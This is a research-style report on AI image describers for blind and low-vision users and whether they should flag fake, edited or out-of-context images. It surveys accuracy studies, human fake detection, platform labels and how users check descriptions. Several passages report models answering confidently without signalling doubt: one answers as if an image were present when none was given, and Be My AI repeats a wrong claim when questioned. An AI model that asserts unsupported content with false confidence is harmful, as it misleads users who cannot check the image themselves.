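# Should AI image describers tell blind users when an image is fake, edited or out of context?

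## How blind people get images described by AI

An AI image describer turns a picture into words for someone who cannot see it. Blind and low-vision people use describers to read labels, find out what is in a room and follow the pictures that other people post online. Some of those pictures are fake, and others are real photographs of a different event from the one in the post. An accurate description of such a picture can still leave the listener believing something false. The describer could add a warning, but the warning might be wrong and make the listener doubt a genuine photograph.

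### Screen readers and alt text

A screen reader is software that reads the contents of a screen aloud or sends them to a braille display. The common ones are JAWS and NVDA on Windows and VoiceOver on iPhones. Screen readers can read written text with little trouble, but they can convey an image only if someone has supplied a description in words.

On a web page, a screen reader speaks an image's alt text, a written description that the page's author attaches to the image. Writing it well takes judgement about the reader as well as the picture. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) points out that a graph for a researcher and a meme on Instagram call for different language and detail.

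Many web authors write no alt text for their images. WebAIM (2025), a web-accessibility organisation, checked the home pages of a million popular websites and found no alt text on 18.5% of the images. Of the images that did have alt text, 13.4% had text of doubtful use, such as a file name or the word "image". Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* summarises WebAIM's next count, in which the average home page had 66.6 images and more than one in four images had missing, repetitive or questionable alt text.

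Facebook, LinkedIn and Microsoft Office now fill some of the gap with automatic alt text. The American Foundation for the Blind gives "Image may contain: outdoor, dog, person, grass" as a typical example. This is better than no description, but it leaves out what the dog is doing and why someone posted the image.

### From volunteers to vision-language models

Before AI could describe images, blind people who wanted more than alt text asked a sighted person, and from about 2010 they could do this remotely. VizWiz, one of the first such services, let users send a photo and a question to a stranger, who answered when they could. Aira connects users to trained interpreters over live video. Be My Eyes, launched in 2015, connects them to volunteers over live video. The company reports more than a million blind and low-vision users and over 10 million volunteers (Be My Eyes, 2026). About 16,000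 new users join each month, according to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*.

Microsoft's Seeing AI was among the first phone apps to describe images without a human's help. Early captioning models were weak. For *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) had 16 blind and low-vision people use an app built on one of Microsoft's models and keep a diary for two weeks. The participants rated their satisfaction at 2.76 out of 5 and their trust at 2.43 out of 4. Only about a third of the descriptions matched what a person would have said about the scene.

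Newer vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text, so a user can ask questions about a picture as well as get a caption. Be My Eyes launched its AI describer, Be My AI, in March 2023. In September 2024 it announced a partnership with Meta, which sells Ray-Ban camera glasses. Seeing AI also moved to the newer models, and anyone can send pictures to general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

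People often use more than one of these tools. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who already used AI for image captions and asked what they used to identify household products. Be My AI was the most common answer, at 77%, followed by Seeing AI (70%), the AI captioning built into screen readers (51%), ChatGPT (38%) and the Ray-Ban glasses (29%). Half of the group also used a remote human helper at least once a week. Respondents tended to prefer a person when safety or accuracy mattered most, and AI when personal privacy did. One explained the preference for AI by saying, "If I ask a human, someone will know."

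Blind people who are comfortable with technology now routinely use AI to describe images. Of the 1,780 people who answered WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 60% commonly use AI to generate image descriptions or alt text, and half use it to analyse complex images. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), an American Foundation for the Blind report based on a 2025 survey, found that 79% of blind and low-vision participants used AI visual description. Of those users, 51% used it at least once a day, compared with 9% of the sighted people who used the same tools. Reading text was the most common purpose (93%), but 78% also used the tools to describe photos that they or others had taken.

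Both samples lean towards enthusiasts. WebAIM surveys anyone who chooses to respond, and the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed disabled people who already used AI at least occasionally, though it defined AI broadly enough to include Siri. The share among all blind people is probably lower.

### From the file to the spoken description

A blind user starts by taking a photo, sharing a picture from another app or asking the screen reader to describe whatever is under its cursor. The app then usually sends a copy of the image over the internet to a company that runs a vision-language model.

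That copy often differs from the original file. The model behind an app accepts only certain formats (Anthropic's Claude takes JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP), so the app has to convert anything else. Garg and colleagues converted every photo in their tests to PNG and removed the transparency layer, because some models handle transparent images badly. Large pictures may also be shrunk. Based on the figures in Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, a picture 3,840 pixels wide is reduced to 2,576 on newer Claude models and to 1,456 on older ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps the original size by default unless the image is very large.

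The software next cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns them into units the model can process alongside words. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 patches.

The app sends the image to the model with an instruction that the user normally never hears. Commercial apps seldom publish theirs, but Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, printed the one they wrote for VisionPal, a research app they modelled on Seeing AI. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe the image in one sentence, leave out anything that would be obvious to a blind person and give information likely to be useful to one. The instruction contained nothing about where the image came from or whether it was genuine. An app's instruction is the easiest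 part of the process for a developer to change, and the developer could add a request to mention signs of fakery.

The model returns text, which the screen reader or the app's own voice speaks, and the user can then ask questions. With each new question, VisionPal sent the image again and the whole conversation so far, so the model could use the image to answer instead of relying on its first description. The 20 participants in the VisionPal study asked follow-up questions in 68% of their 551 diary entries, usually to learn about a small detail or have a label read out word for word.

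Two kinds of information can be lost along the way. One is the metadata, which is data stored in an image file alongside the picture, such as the date, the camera, sometimes the place, and in some files a signed record of edits. OpenAI states that its models do not process metadata or original file names, and the same limit is in its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* for users of the chatbot. Anthropic says that Claude receives no metadata from images and cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated. An app's developer can still choose to have the app read the metadata with ordinary software before the upload and pass the result to the model as text.

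If the user shares only the picture from a social network post, the model also doesn't get the caption, the account name, the date or any replies pointing out that the picture is old or false. A screenshot of the whole post keeps the visible text, but it is a new file without the original photo's metadata.

### How often descriptions are wrong

First descriptions of ordinary photographs are now mostly accurate. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues compared VisionPal's descriptions with the photos and found that 91.8% contained no invented details, 7.5% contained one, and 0.7% contained two or more. In one faulty description, the model described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light. But each description was only one sentence long, which limited the opportunity for errors, and the scoring ignored omissions.

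The model did worse on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer another 10.8%. Many of the errors were small and hard to notice, such as giving a medicine dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. When one participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it, the model said there was none, but a friend standing nearby could see it.

Photo quality greatly affects how well AI models describe an image. Garg and colleagues had four models caption 1,859 photos blind people had taken of household products, all clear enough for a sighted person to identify the product. They counted a caption as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right.

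| Model | Clear photos (729) | Photos with a fault (1,130) | Photos with two or more faults (670 of the 1,130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B (Meta) | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B (Allen Institute for AI) | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The faults were mostly blur, bad framing and rotation, which are hard to avoid for a photographer who cannot see the screen. These models, like the GPT-4o in the diary study, date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors probably do better. Sighted people or image generators make most of the pictures in a social media feed, and these pictures tend to be sharp and the right way up. The column for clear photos is therefore probably the better guide to how well a describer handles a posted picture, although neither study tested posted pictures separately.

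Users of these tools report similarly mixed results. In Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, 57% of all users of AI description, sighted and blind, called the results mostly accurate and 8% called them extremely accurate. But 21% of the blind and low-vision users said that a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One person asked for the directions on a tube of ointment and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". That error was obvious, but a less absurd one might not be. A respondent to Garg and colleagues said an app had mistaken canned pears for canned peaches, in a household where the husband is allergic to peaches.

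More than half of that survey's respondents rarely or never checked product captions with a sighted person. The wording of an answer also doesn't reliably show when a check would be worthwhile. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) cites recent research that found AI systems often answer without signalling uncertainty when the visual evidence is weak.

### Accurate descriptions of misleading images

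All of these errors are wrong descriptions of genuine images. The can held pears, and a better model, a sharper photo or a sighted friend would have corrected the mistake. Fake, edited or out-of-context images pose a different problem, because the description can match the picture while the picture itself, or what someone claims about it, is false. Improving the model's accuracy does not help by itself, since a more accurate model will describe the fake more accurately.

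Images can mislead like this in three ways, and one invented example illustrates all three. Someone posts on a social network that a river burst its banks last night and flooded the hospital in a named town. The post includes one picture and a request for donations.

- **Version A, a synthetic image.** Someone typed a request into an image generator, which produced the whole scene. The corridor does not exist, and neither do the people in it.
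- **Version B, a manipulated image.** Someone took a real photograph of the hospital's corridor on a dry day and used an editing tool to add rising water. The building, the beds and the nurse are real.
- **Version C, an out-of-context image.** The photograph is genuine and nobody has altered it, but it shows a flood at another hospital, in another country, several years ago.

The hospital in the post may or may not have flooded. In none of the three versions does the picture show that it did. A describer could add an authenticity flag, meaning any statement that an image is, or may be, synthetic, manipulated or out of context. Without one, a blind person who shares the picture with a describer might hear this:

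> Brown water floods a hospital corridor and reaches the mattresses of two empty beds. A nurse in blue scrubs wades past them with a cardboard box in her arms.

Those two sentences fit versions A, B and C equally well. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues marked a description down only for details that nothing in the picture supported, so this one would get full marks for all three versions.

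## How an accurate description of a false image can mislead

The description of the flooded corridor misleads because it leaves out visible signs that something is wrong with the picture, its wording implies that a camera recorded a real flood, and its confident tone gives the listener no reason to ask further questions. How much information a blind person loses depends on what a sighted person would have noticed, which is often less than people assume.

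### Details that never reach the text

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) sorts the visible defects in AI-generated images into five groups. One includes people with extra fingers, merged bodies or an empty gaze. Another includes pictures that look too glossy or have one part that doesn't match the rest. A third includes distorted lettering. The other two are breaches of physics and socially or culturally implausible scenes. Some generators also print a visible watermark in a corner.

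A short description has very little room for details that suggest an image is fake. A sixth finger on the nurse's hand would take up a tiny part of the corridor picture, and a describer with an instruction like VisionPal's has to cover the whole scene in one sentence.

Models also sometimes describe what is normal instead of what is in the picture. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 vision-language models with simple questions about photos and scans of rare but genuine anatomy. When a hand had more than five fingers, the models answered "five" in 74% of cases. Their average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy, compared with 83% for three medical students on the rare anatomy. Telling the models that the image might show a rare variant raised most scores by only 4 to 14 percentage points. A model that counts five fingers on a real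 six-fingered hand will presumably make the same mistake with a synthetic one.

A describer may also make a suspicious sign seem ordinary by reading its garbled text as real words. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, describes models that silently correct a writer's spelling. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish for "bees", but left the misspelling "permamentes" unchanged. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that models read real words well but fail when the letters form plausible nonsense, as they often do on garbled signs in synthetic images.

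Asking directly about defects helps with some models and hardly at all with others. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 475 generated images, each with one obvious defect, by asking whether a defect was present. Human raters caught every defect. Sixteen of the models missed more than half, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which caught 4.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 47.6%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 99.4%, but it also reported a defect in about half of the genuine photographs. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better. But an ordinary request for a description doesn't mention defects, so models would probably report fewer of them than they did in this test.

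### What the wording implies

A description can suggest something false even if it leaves out nothing important. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful, which includes telling the truth and giving as much information as the conversation needs. If a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver infers that the garage is probably open, because a helpful person would have mentioned it if it were closed. Grice called this kind of inference a conversational implicature.

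The word "photo" in "a photo of a flooded hospital" means that a camera took the picture. That is false for version A, the synthetic image, misleading for version B, where the water was added to a real corridor, and true for version C, the old photograph of another flood. "An image showing a flooded hospital" is accurate for all three, but a listener may still assume it is a photograph, because a helpful describer would have mentioned if the picture was a drawing or came from an image generator.

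*From Provenance to Aberrations* (Das, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2024) points out that web accessibility guidelines advise against naming an image's style, on the assumption that the image is a photo. If writers mention the medium only when it is unusual, blind readers have reason to assume that an image is a photo unless the alt text says otherwise.

The invented description in the previous section, "Brown water floods a hospital corridor", goes further than either phrase because it reports the flood without mentioning a picture.

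One objection to applying Grice here is that his inference works only if the speaker is in a position to know. Someone who understands that a describer often can't recognise a synthetic image should conclude nothing when it gives no warning. That is right, but it relies on the listener knowing the tool's limits. In 2023, nine of the 16 screen reader users in Das and colleagues' study did not know what AI-generated images were. Awareness has surely grown since then, but someone who knows that fakes exist may still not know whether a particular app would flag one.

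The inference matters because people treat photographs as evidence. Kendall Walton argued in "Transparent Pictures" (1984) that we literally see things through photographs, much as we see them through a mirror or a telescope. Unlike a painting, a photograph depends on what was in front of the camera rather than on what its maker believed was there. Walton also imagined a machine that turned the light from a scene directly into printed words. He denied that anyone would see the scene through its output, partly because people make different mistakes when reading than when looking. A reader may confuse "house" with "hearse", while a viewer is more likely to confuse a house with a barn.

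An AI describer is much like Walton's machine. On his account, a blind listener receives a report about the photograph and does not see the corridor through that report, even when the photograph is genuine.

Regina Rini's "Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop" (2020) shows why that difference matters. Rini argues that recordings make other people's reports more reliable, because we can check a claim against a recording and because people speak more carefully when they know that one may exist. Convincing fakes weaken both effects. A blind person checking the hospital post can compare it only with a description of the picture, which is another report. If someone made the picture to match the post, an accurate description will match the post too.

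### Why the listener hears no doubt

A sighted person who finds a picture odd can look again, but a blind listener has to decide from the description alone whether to ask another question. A fluent description gives few clues that something may be wrong with the image.

Models' answers seldom express doubt. Mayer and colleagues gave leading models the option to answer "unsure", but the models chose it for only 2.5% of the images of rare anatomy, where even the best model got most answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two models no picture and asked them to choose the best description of a defect, with "no image was provided" among the options. GPT-5.4 chose that option every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 32.1% of the time and otherwise answered as though it had a picture.

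Follow-up questions could make up for some of this, but the VisionPal participants mostly used them for small details and labels. Users would need to be suspicious already to ask whether a picture looks fake, and an ordinary description of a nurse in a flooded corridor gives them no reason to be.

### What screen reader users wanted to know about AI images

Das and colleagues asked blind people directly what a description of an AI-generated image should contain. They recruited 16 sighted people who made such images and 16 people who used screen readers. The creators supplied the images, and the researchers prepared four versions of alt text for each:

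- the prompt, meaning the text that the creator had typed into the image generator;
- a description by the creator;
- a description by two of the researchers, who had long experience of alt text and had not read the prompt;
- the output of an AI captioning model from early 2023.

Each screen reader user ranked the versions for four images from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing who or what had written them, and then wrote an ideal version.

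| Alt text | Average length in characters | Average rank from screen reader users | Average rank from creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 403 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| Creator | 216 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| Captioning model | 47 | 2.97 | 3.22 |
| Prompt | 99 | 3.03 | 3.18 |

Prompts did badly as alt text partly because they describe what the creator wanted, which the generator may not have produced. Ten of the 64 prompts included something missing from the picture. One specified a white Stratocaster guitar, but the image had no guitar. This was a practical concern because Google Workspace had begun using prompts as automatic alt text in August 2023.

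Most of the screen reader users wanted to know when an image came from AI. Of the 27 images with a visible watermark, the creators mentioned the mark in only five of their original descriptions. After reading the experts' versions, they included it in 16 of their ideal descriptions. The screen reader users included it for 23 of the images. One of them cited a realistic fake of Barack Obama and Angela Merkel dancing on a beach as an example of the danger. Another argued for equal access, saying that "whatever's in the visual image should be in the alt text."

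Reading out the watermark did not always make it clear that an image was AI-generated. One participant heard the name of the image generator in a description of a robot and wondered if it was the robot's name. Participants preferred plain wording such as "AI-generated image".

Participants disagreed about whether to describe visual defects. One creator pointed out that people might recognise an image as fake from an extra finger. Some screen reader users liked hearing about such details, while one called them "useless verbosity". Another was happy to have a strange hand described but thought that attributing it to an AI model was "just opinion". When the screen reader users wrote their own descriptions, they mentioned defects in three cases and never labelled them as AI errors. Some liked hedges such as "appears to be", which let a describer convey uncertainty.

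These preferences come from a small group of people who knew that every image was AI-generated. Most of the images were playful, such as a hamster with a bird's beak. The study is good evidence that many screen reader users want to hear about an image's origin, but it did not measure how often an unflagged fake deceives them.

### How well sighted people spot fakes

A blind listener loses a clue that an image is fake only if a sighted viewer would have had one. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 36 studies of still images of faces, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing, though results varied widely between studies.

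Results from recent tests vary just as much. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people tried to tell real portraits from ones made with ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. They were right 85.2% of the time, although accuracy among phone users fell by about six points with each decade of age. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people were right 54% of the time on pictures chosen to be difficult.

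A single accuracy figure can hide a habit of calling everything real. Comparing how often people call fakes fake with how often they call genuine pictures fake is more useful. If the two rates are the same, people are not distinguishing fakes from genuine pictures. The table compares these rates using figures from three sources. The portrait row comes from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which analyses public data from a test with the same two generators. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, compared everyday scenes with sensitive, high-stakes ones. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used silent five-second videos of people speaking, with fakes from seven recent generators.

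| Material | Fakes that people called fake | Genuine items that people called fake | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 84.7% | 14.3% | 70 |
| Everyday scenes | 58.3% | 20.0% | 38 |
| Videos of speakers | 52.6% | 24.0% | 29 |
| Sensitive scenes | 39.6% | 20.6% | 19 |

People labelled 52.6% of the fakes as fake but only 24% of the genuine clips, so they could partly tell the two apart. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as near chance. In the last three rows, people had some clues, though weak ones.

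Faces from newer generators can be easier to spot as fake than faces from older ones. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before any training, people judging one face at a time were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020, compared with about 78% for images made through GPT-5 and about 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The newer faces had fewer mangled ears and earrings, but many looked too polished, which people noticed more easily. A few minutes of training on GPT-5's typical flaws raised one group's accuracy from 82% to 94%.

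Fake images don't have to look that polished, though. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) made fake photos of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and spoiled food. Their prompts included the faults of ordinary snapshots, such as poor lighting and background clutter. The 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro Image and 51.0% for Flux 2 Max, the two strongest generators, which is no better than chance. Someone faking a flood photo to collect donations has good reason to ask for the same faults.

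All of these people knew they were looking for fakes. Someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't, so sighted viewers probably notice less in daily life than in these tests.

### A parallel with deaf viewers

Deaf people face a similar problem with faked voices. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) showed 80 participants 30 short videos each of people talking. The participants were 31 hearing people, 15 hard of hearing people, 17 deaf people and 17 users of cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve electrically. Half of the videos were genuine. In the others, the researchers had faked the voice, the face or lip movements, or both sound and picture.

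When only the voice was fake, hearing participants caught 90.3% of the fakes and deaf participants caught 41.2%. The deaf participants also called 33.3% of genuine clips fake, so the voice-only fakes looked much like genuine clips to them. When the picture was fake as well, deaf participants caught 85.0% and hearing participants 87.1%. The deaf participants did badly only when the evidence was in a channel they could not inspect, which Pasternak and colleagues call "evidentiary absence".

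The deaf participants also did not always sense that they were missing something. When they felt confident in their judgment of a voice-only fake, they were wrong 68.2% of the time. The voice-only results rest on 34 judgments, two from each deaf participant, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 90% and 41% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

Participants with limited access to sound (those who were deaf, hard of hearing or had cochlear implants) also called 29.7% of genuine clips fake, compared with 11.2% for hearing participants.

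The researchers showed the clips without captions, but they argue that captions would make a faked voice more dangerous to a deaf viewer, because captions convey the false message without the strange sounds that might expose it. An image description likewise conveys the content of a fake picture without the visual flaws that might expose it. Pasternak and colleagues suggest that captioners could add notes such as "[distorted voice]". The equivalent for an image describer would be an authenticity flag. They did not test blind people, so their study supports the parallel but does not show how large the effect would be for images.

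### What a blind listener loses in each version of the flood picture

In **Version A, the synthetic image**, how much a blind listener loses depends on how carefully someone made the picture. If the generator's watermark is still in the corner or the sign above the ward is gibberish, a sighted viewer may recognise the fake at a glance, and the blind listener loses a great deal if the description omits that clue. If the maker used one of the strongest generators and asked for bad lighting, Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the sighted viewer would be guessing too. Of the measurements above, the 19-point difference for sensitive scenes is probably the best match for a flooded hospital, and it suggests a real but modest loss.

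The loss is harder to estimate for **Version B**, the manipulated image, because the tests of still images described above mostly used wholly synthetic fakes. The clues would be in a few small places, such as the line where the water meets the bed legs or a missing reflection. A short description would almost certainly leave them out. But sighted viewers have a disadvantage here too, because someone who knows the hospital would recognise the corridor and might trust the picture more as a result.

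With **Version C, the out-of-context image**, the blind listener is at almost no disadvantage compared with a sighted viewer, because the pixels contain no trace of fakery. A sighted viewer might notice a sign in the wrong language, but a describer can read that sign out. Otherwise both need information from outside the picture, such as an earlier copy of the photograph or a warning label from the platform, which helps the blind listener only if the screen reader can reach it.

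## How blind people now judge whether an image is real

A blind person who doubts the flooded hospital post can look for clues around the picture, such as a title, hashtag, comment or platform label. They can also check the description with another app or a friend. Researchers have studied both approaches with blind people, but the studies rarely used fake photographs.

### Signs of AI that people noticed in posts

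Ide, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Signals of Provenance*, came closest to testing how blind people judge whether an image is real. They interviewed 28 people in the United States over Zoom for about an hour each. Fifteen were sighted and 13 were blind or had low vision. After general questions about AI-generated media, participants shared their screens and opened AI-generated posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

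The researchers had chosen 12 posts: eight videos, two audio clips and two posts of still images. The videos included a face-swapped scene from *The Great Gatsby* and a satirical conversation between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. One image post showed the actor Will Smith dressed as a Muslim, and the other showed Aitana Lopez, a virtual influencer, in the New York subway. Every post carried some sign that AI had made it, although for one post the only sign was in the comments.

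The table gives the number of people who used each kind of sign before the interviewer prompted them.

| Where the sign was | Blind and low-vision people (of 13) | Sighted people (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 5 | 4 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 4 |
| Description | 3 | 8 |
| Comments | 1 | 6 |
| Visible watermark | 0 | 8 |
| One-line AI label | 0 | 5 |
| AI notice inside an expandable description | 1 | 1 |
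| AI label that alternates with the location | 0 | 1 |

The two groups did about equally well with titles and hashtags, which are text that a screen reader can speak. The gap was widest for visible watermarks, which are part of the picture. In groups this small, the difference for comments could be due to chance, but 0 against 8 for watermarks is hard to explain that way. The last row means little, because that label existed only in Instagram's phone app and most participants used laptops.

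Even among sighted participants, two thirds did not use the one-line label, although they had just spent part of the session talking about AI.

The sample was also small and unusually well educated, and 29% of participants had a background in AI or machine learning. More importantly, the researchers used material that was openly marked as AI, and someone faking a flood to collect donations is unlikely to add an "AI" hashtag. None of the watermarked posts was a still image. The study is good evidence that blind people miss disclosures that sighted people find, but it did not measure how often either group believes an undisclosed fake photograph.

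Blind participants otherwise relied mainly on sound. People in the study mentioned tone, pitch and breathing as clues to a synthetic voice, none of which a photograph has. When Ide and colleagues chose the 12 posts, they expected blind people to have difficulty recognising eight as AI-generated, and sighted people to have difficulty with three. They expected the subway picture to be difficult for both groups, and noted that nothing in its description would make a blind person suspicious.

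Listening is unreliable even when there is a voice to hear. DePaul University's *Inclusive Security*, a page summarising its researchers' work, reports that blind and low-vision people find audio deepfakes hard to spot, whatever their experience with synthetic voices. Pasternak and colleagues, reviewing the field in September 2026, describe earlier deepfake studies with blind people as tests of sound, the channel those people rely on. Little research has measured how well blind people can recognise a fake picture from its description.

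### Why screen readers miss the labels

A sighted person can take in a post and its label at a glance, but a screen reader presents the page one item at a time, in an order that depends on the page's code. Users can skip ahead by heading only if the developers marked the headings properly. One of Ide and colleagues' blind participants said poor heading structure made the one-line label hard to find. Blind participants in the study also spent a long time near the top of the screen, so they seldom reached the comments without a prompt.

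Some posts had a visible watermark, such as "AI commercial" or "AI Cover", written across the picture. Blind participants were generally unaware of these words because they were part of the image, and the participants' screen readers did not read text inside videos. One participant said, "It says the AI-generated content, but we cannot see it." An AI describer could read the words aloud if its instruction allowed it.

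YouTube put its notice inside a description that viewers had to expand. The only blind participant who found it without help took its wording, "altered or synthetic", to mean that someone had edited the video, not necessarily that AI had made it. Unlike still images, videos also have a soundtrack that overlaps with the screen reader's speech, so people who want to hear the video may put off exploring the page.

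Sometimes a screen reader cannot read the label aloud. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Accessibility for Trust and Safety Flows* reports an audit from around the time of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. On Android, the screen reader skipped an election label on Twitter and a "missing context" label on Facebook. It also skipped the text of Facebook's explanation, even after the explanation was opened.

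The auditors also noted that when a platform covers a post with a warning that sighted users have to click through, a screen reader ignores the cover and reads the post underneath. They found that platforms often place labels after the content, too, so a blind user hears the whole false claim before learning that it is false. The auditors suspected that this weakens the label, but they did not test it. The apps have changed since the audit, so the specific faults may be gone.

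An accessible label helps only if the platform adds one. According to Ide and colleagues, Instagram in 2025 required creators to label realistic AI-generated video and audio but not images. It labelled an image automatically if the creator had used one of Meta's AI tools or if Meta detected a signal that another tool had left in the file. A fake flood picture without such a signal could appear with no label.

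### Alt text that left out the AI

Instagram provided alt text for the subway picture, and one blind participant praised its description of a model who "stands confidently against a black pillar in an urban subway station". The alt text did not mention that AI had made the picture. The post had an AI label elsewhere, but a person who read only the alt text would not have learned that the woman does not exist.

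Other platforms may soon have the same problem. TikTok (2025) introduced alt text for photo posts and began testing an AI feature that writes it. Depending on how TikTok designs the feature, the descriptions may not mention an image's origin.

Participants disagreed about whether alt text was the right place for this information. One pointed out that Facebook and Microsoft Word already mark some image descriptions as automatically generated, and suggested adding a similar note when the image itself comes from AI. Such a note would need careful wording, because "AI-generated" at the end of alt text could refer to the image or the description.

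Another participant objected that alt text should describe only what is visible and that disclosure is "not the job of alt text". She also distrusted automatic descriptions. Facebook had described a photo of a puppy curled up in her lap as a picture of a child and a cat.

Participants agreed more about what a good disclosure would be like. They wanted plain words, and several wanted to know how much of a post AI had made. One JAWS screen reader user liked signs of AI in YouTube titles because JAWS read the title aloud as soon as the page opened. Most blind participants wanted to hear about AI before the content started, and the group strongly preferred an audible notice. One complained that badly coded pop-ups can be impossible to close. A sighted participant preferred to learn about AI afterwards because an early notice might prejudice people against the content.

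### Warnings about false posts

An AI label would not help with version C of the flood picture, which is a genuine photograph of another hospital. The platform would need to warn that the post's claim was false or lacked context, and blind people often miss those warnings too.

Sharevski and Zeidieh (2023), in *Designing and Conducting Usability Research on Social Media Misinformation*, describe interviews with 29 blind and low-vision people, 23 of whom used a screen reader. To test warning labels, the researchers had participants open real public posts on their own devices. They found that 62% did not notice the labels or did not pay attention when the screen reader spoke them, and only 28% used the labels to judge whether a post was accurate.

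Some people also objected to the labels' content. YouTube's had several links and confusing text, while Facebook's did not identify the fact-checkers or explain why anyone should believe them. Some participants considered the labels an intrusion on free speech and wanted platforms to remove them.

These objections affect how to read a statistic in Ide and colleagues' paper, which cites Sharevski and Zeidieh for the claim that warnings were ineffective for 72.4% of visually impaired users because of poor accessibility and design. That percentage is 21 of 29 people, which matches the number who did not use the labels. But some of them may have heard a label and rejected it. Better accessibility would probably make the labels available to many of the 21, but it would not persuade all of them.

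Sharevski and Zeidieh (2025), in *I Don't Think TikTok Really Cares About the Truth*, interviewed 13 blind and low-vision TikTok users and found that the platform's warning cues were inaccessible in 93% of cases. Participants proposed "audio frictions", audible warnings that would explain why a post might be misleading.

### How blind people check a description

When the platform gives no usable warning, a blind person can still question the description. Most research on this is about everyday objects and documents. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the United States in September and October 2023. All of them used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, which was then new.

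Many participants compared an app's answer with what they already knew. One person tried Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar did not sell. Others used touch or hearing. An app said a package might be an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the man holding it could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Another participant could partly tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them.

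Participants also asked sighted people, sometimes casually. A teacher was surprised when Be My AI described a vending machine in the staff room, because staff rooms at other schools had not had one. A colleague confirmed it was there. For important matters, participants planned to ask someone they trusted.

Participants often used a second app to check the first, but this did not always settle the question. One participant photographed a room and got conflicting answers from TapTapSee and Seeing AI about what was in it, including whether one object was a clock or a hat. The participant had no way to tell which app was right.

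The 15 blind and low-vision people in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) had similar habits. They retook photos, compared tools and asked other people. They used AI descriptions for pictures in messages and on social media, as well as for clothes and printed text, and rated the descriptions' reliability at 4.56 out of 7 on average.

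Blind people can question a chatbot about its description of an image. Rudaiba Adnin and Maitraye Das studied 19 blind screen reader users in 2024, and Das summarises the results in *From Practice to Perception*. Participants repeated a question in a new chat, tried another chatbot or used a search engine to look for a more trustworthy source. Some asked the chatbot for evidence. In one case, Be My AI had described a man walking with a guide dog and identified the dog as a Rottweiler. When a participant asked if it was sure about the breed, it reaffirmed its answer. When he asked it to prove that the animal was a guide dog, it replied that it was not sure.

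Questioning the model's description can also fail to correct a mistake. In one photo, Be My AI mistook a white cane for a hiking pole. When a participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study asked directly whether the object was a white cane, the model still called it a hiking pole.

*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of 3D modelling tools for blind makers, reviews this research and concludes that blind users "cannot independently confirm whether AI outputs are accurate". That is too strong for an object like a can of beans, which a person can shake to check, but it is close to right for a picture on a screen. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants avoided using AI for tasks that were hard to verify, giving picture descriptions as an example.

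### Which checks could expose a fake

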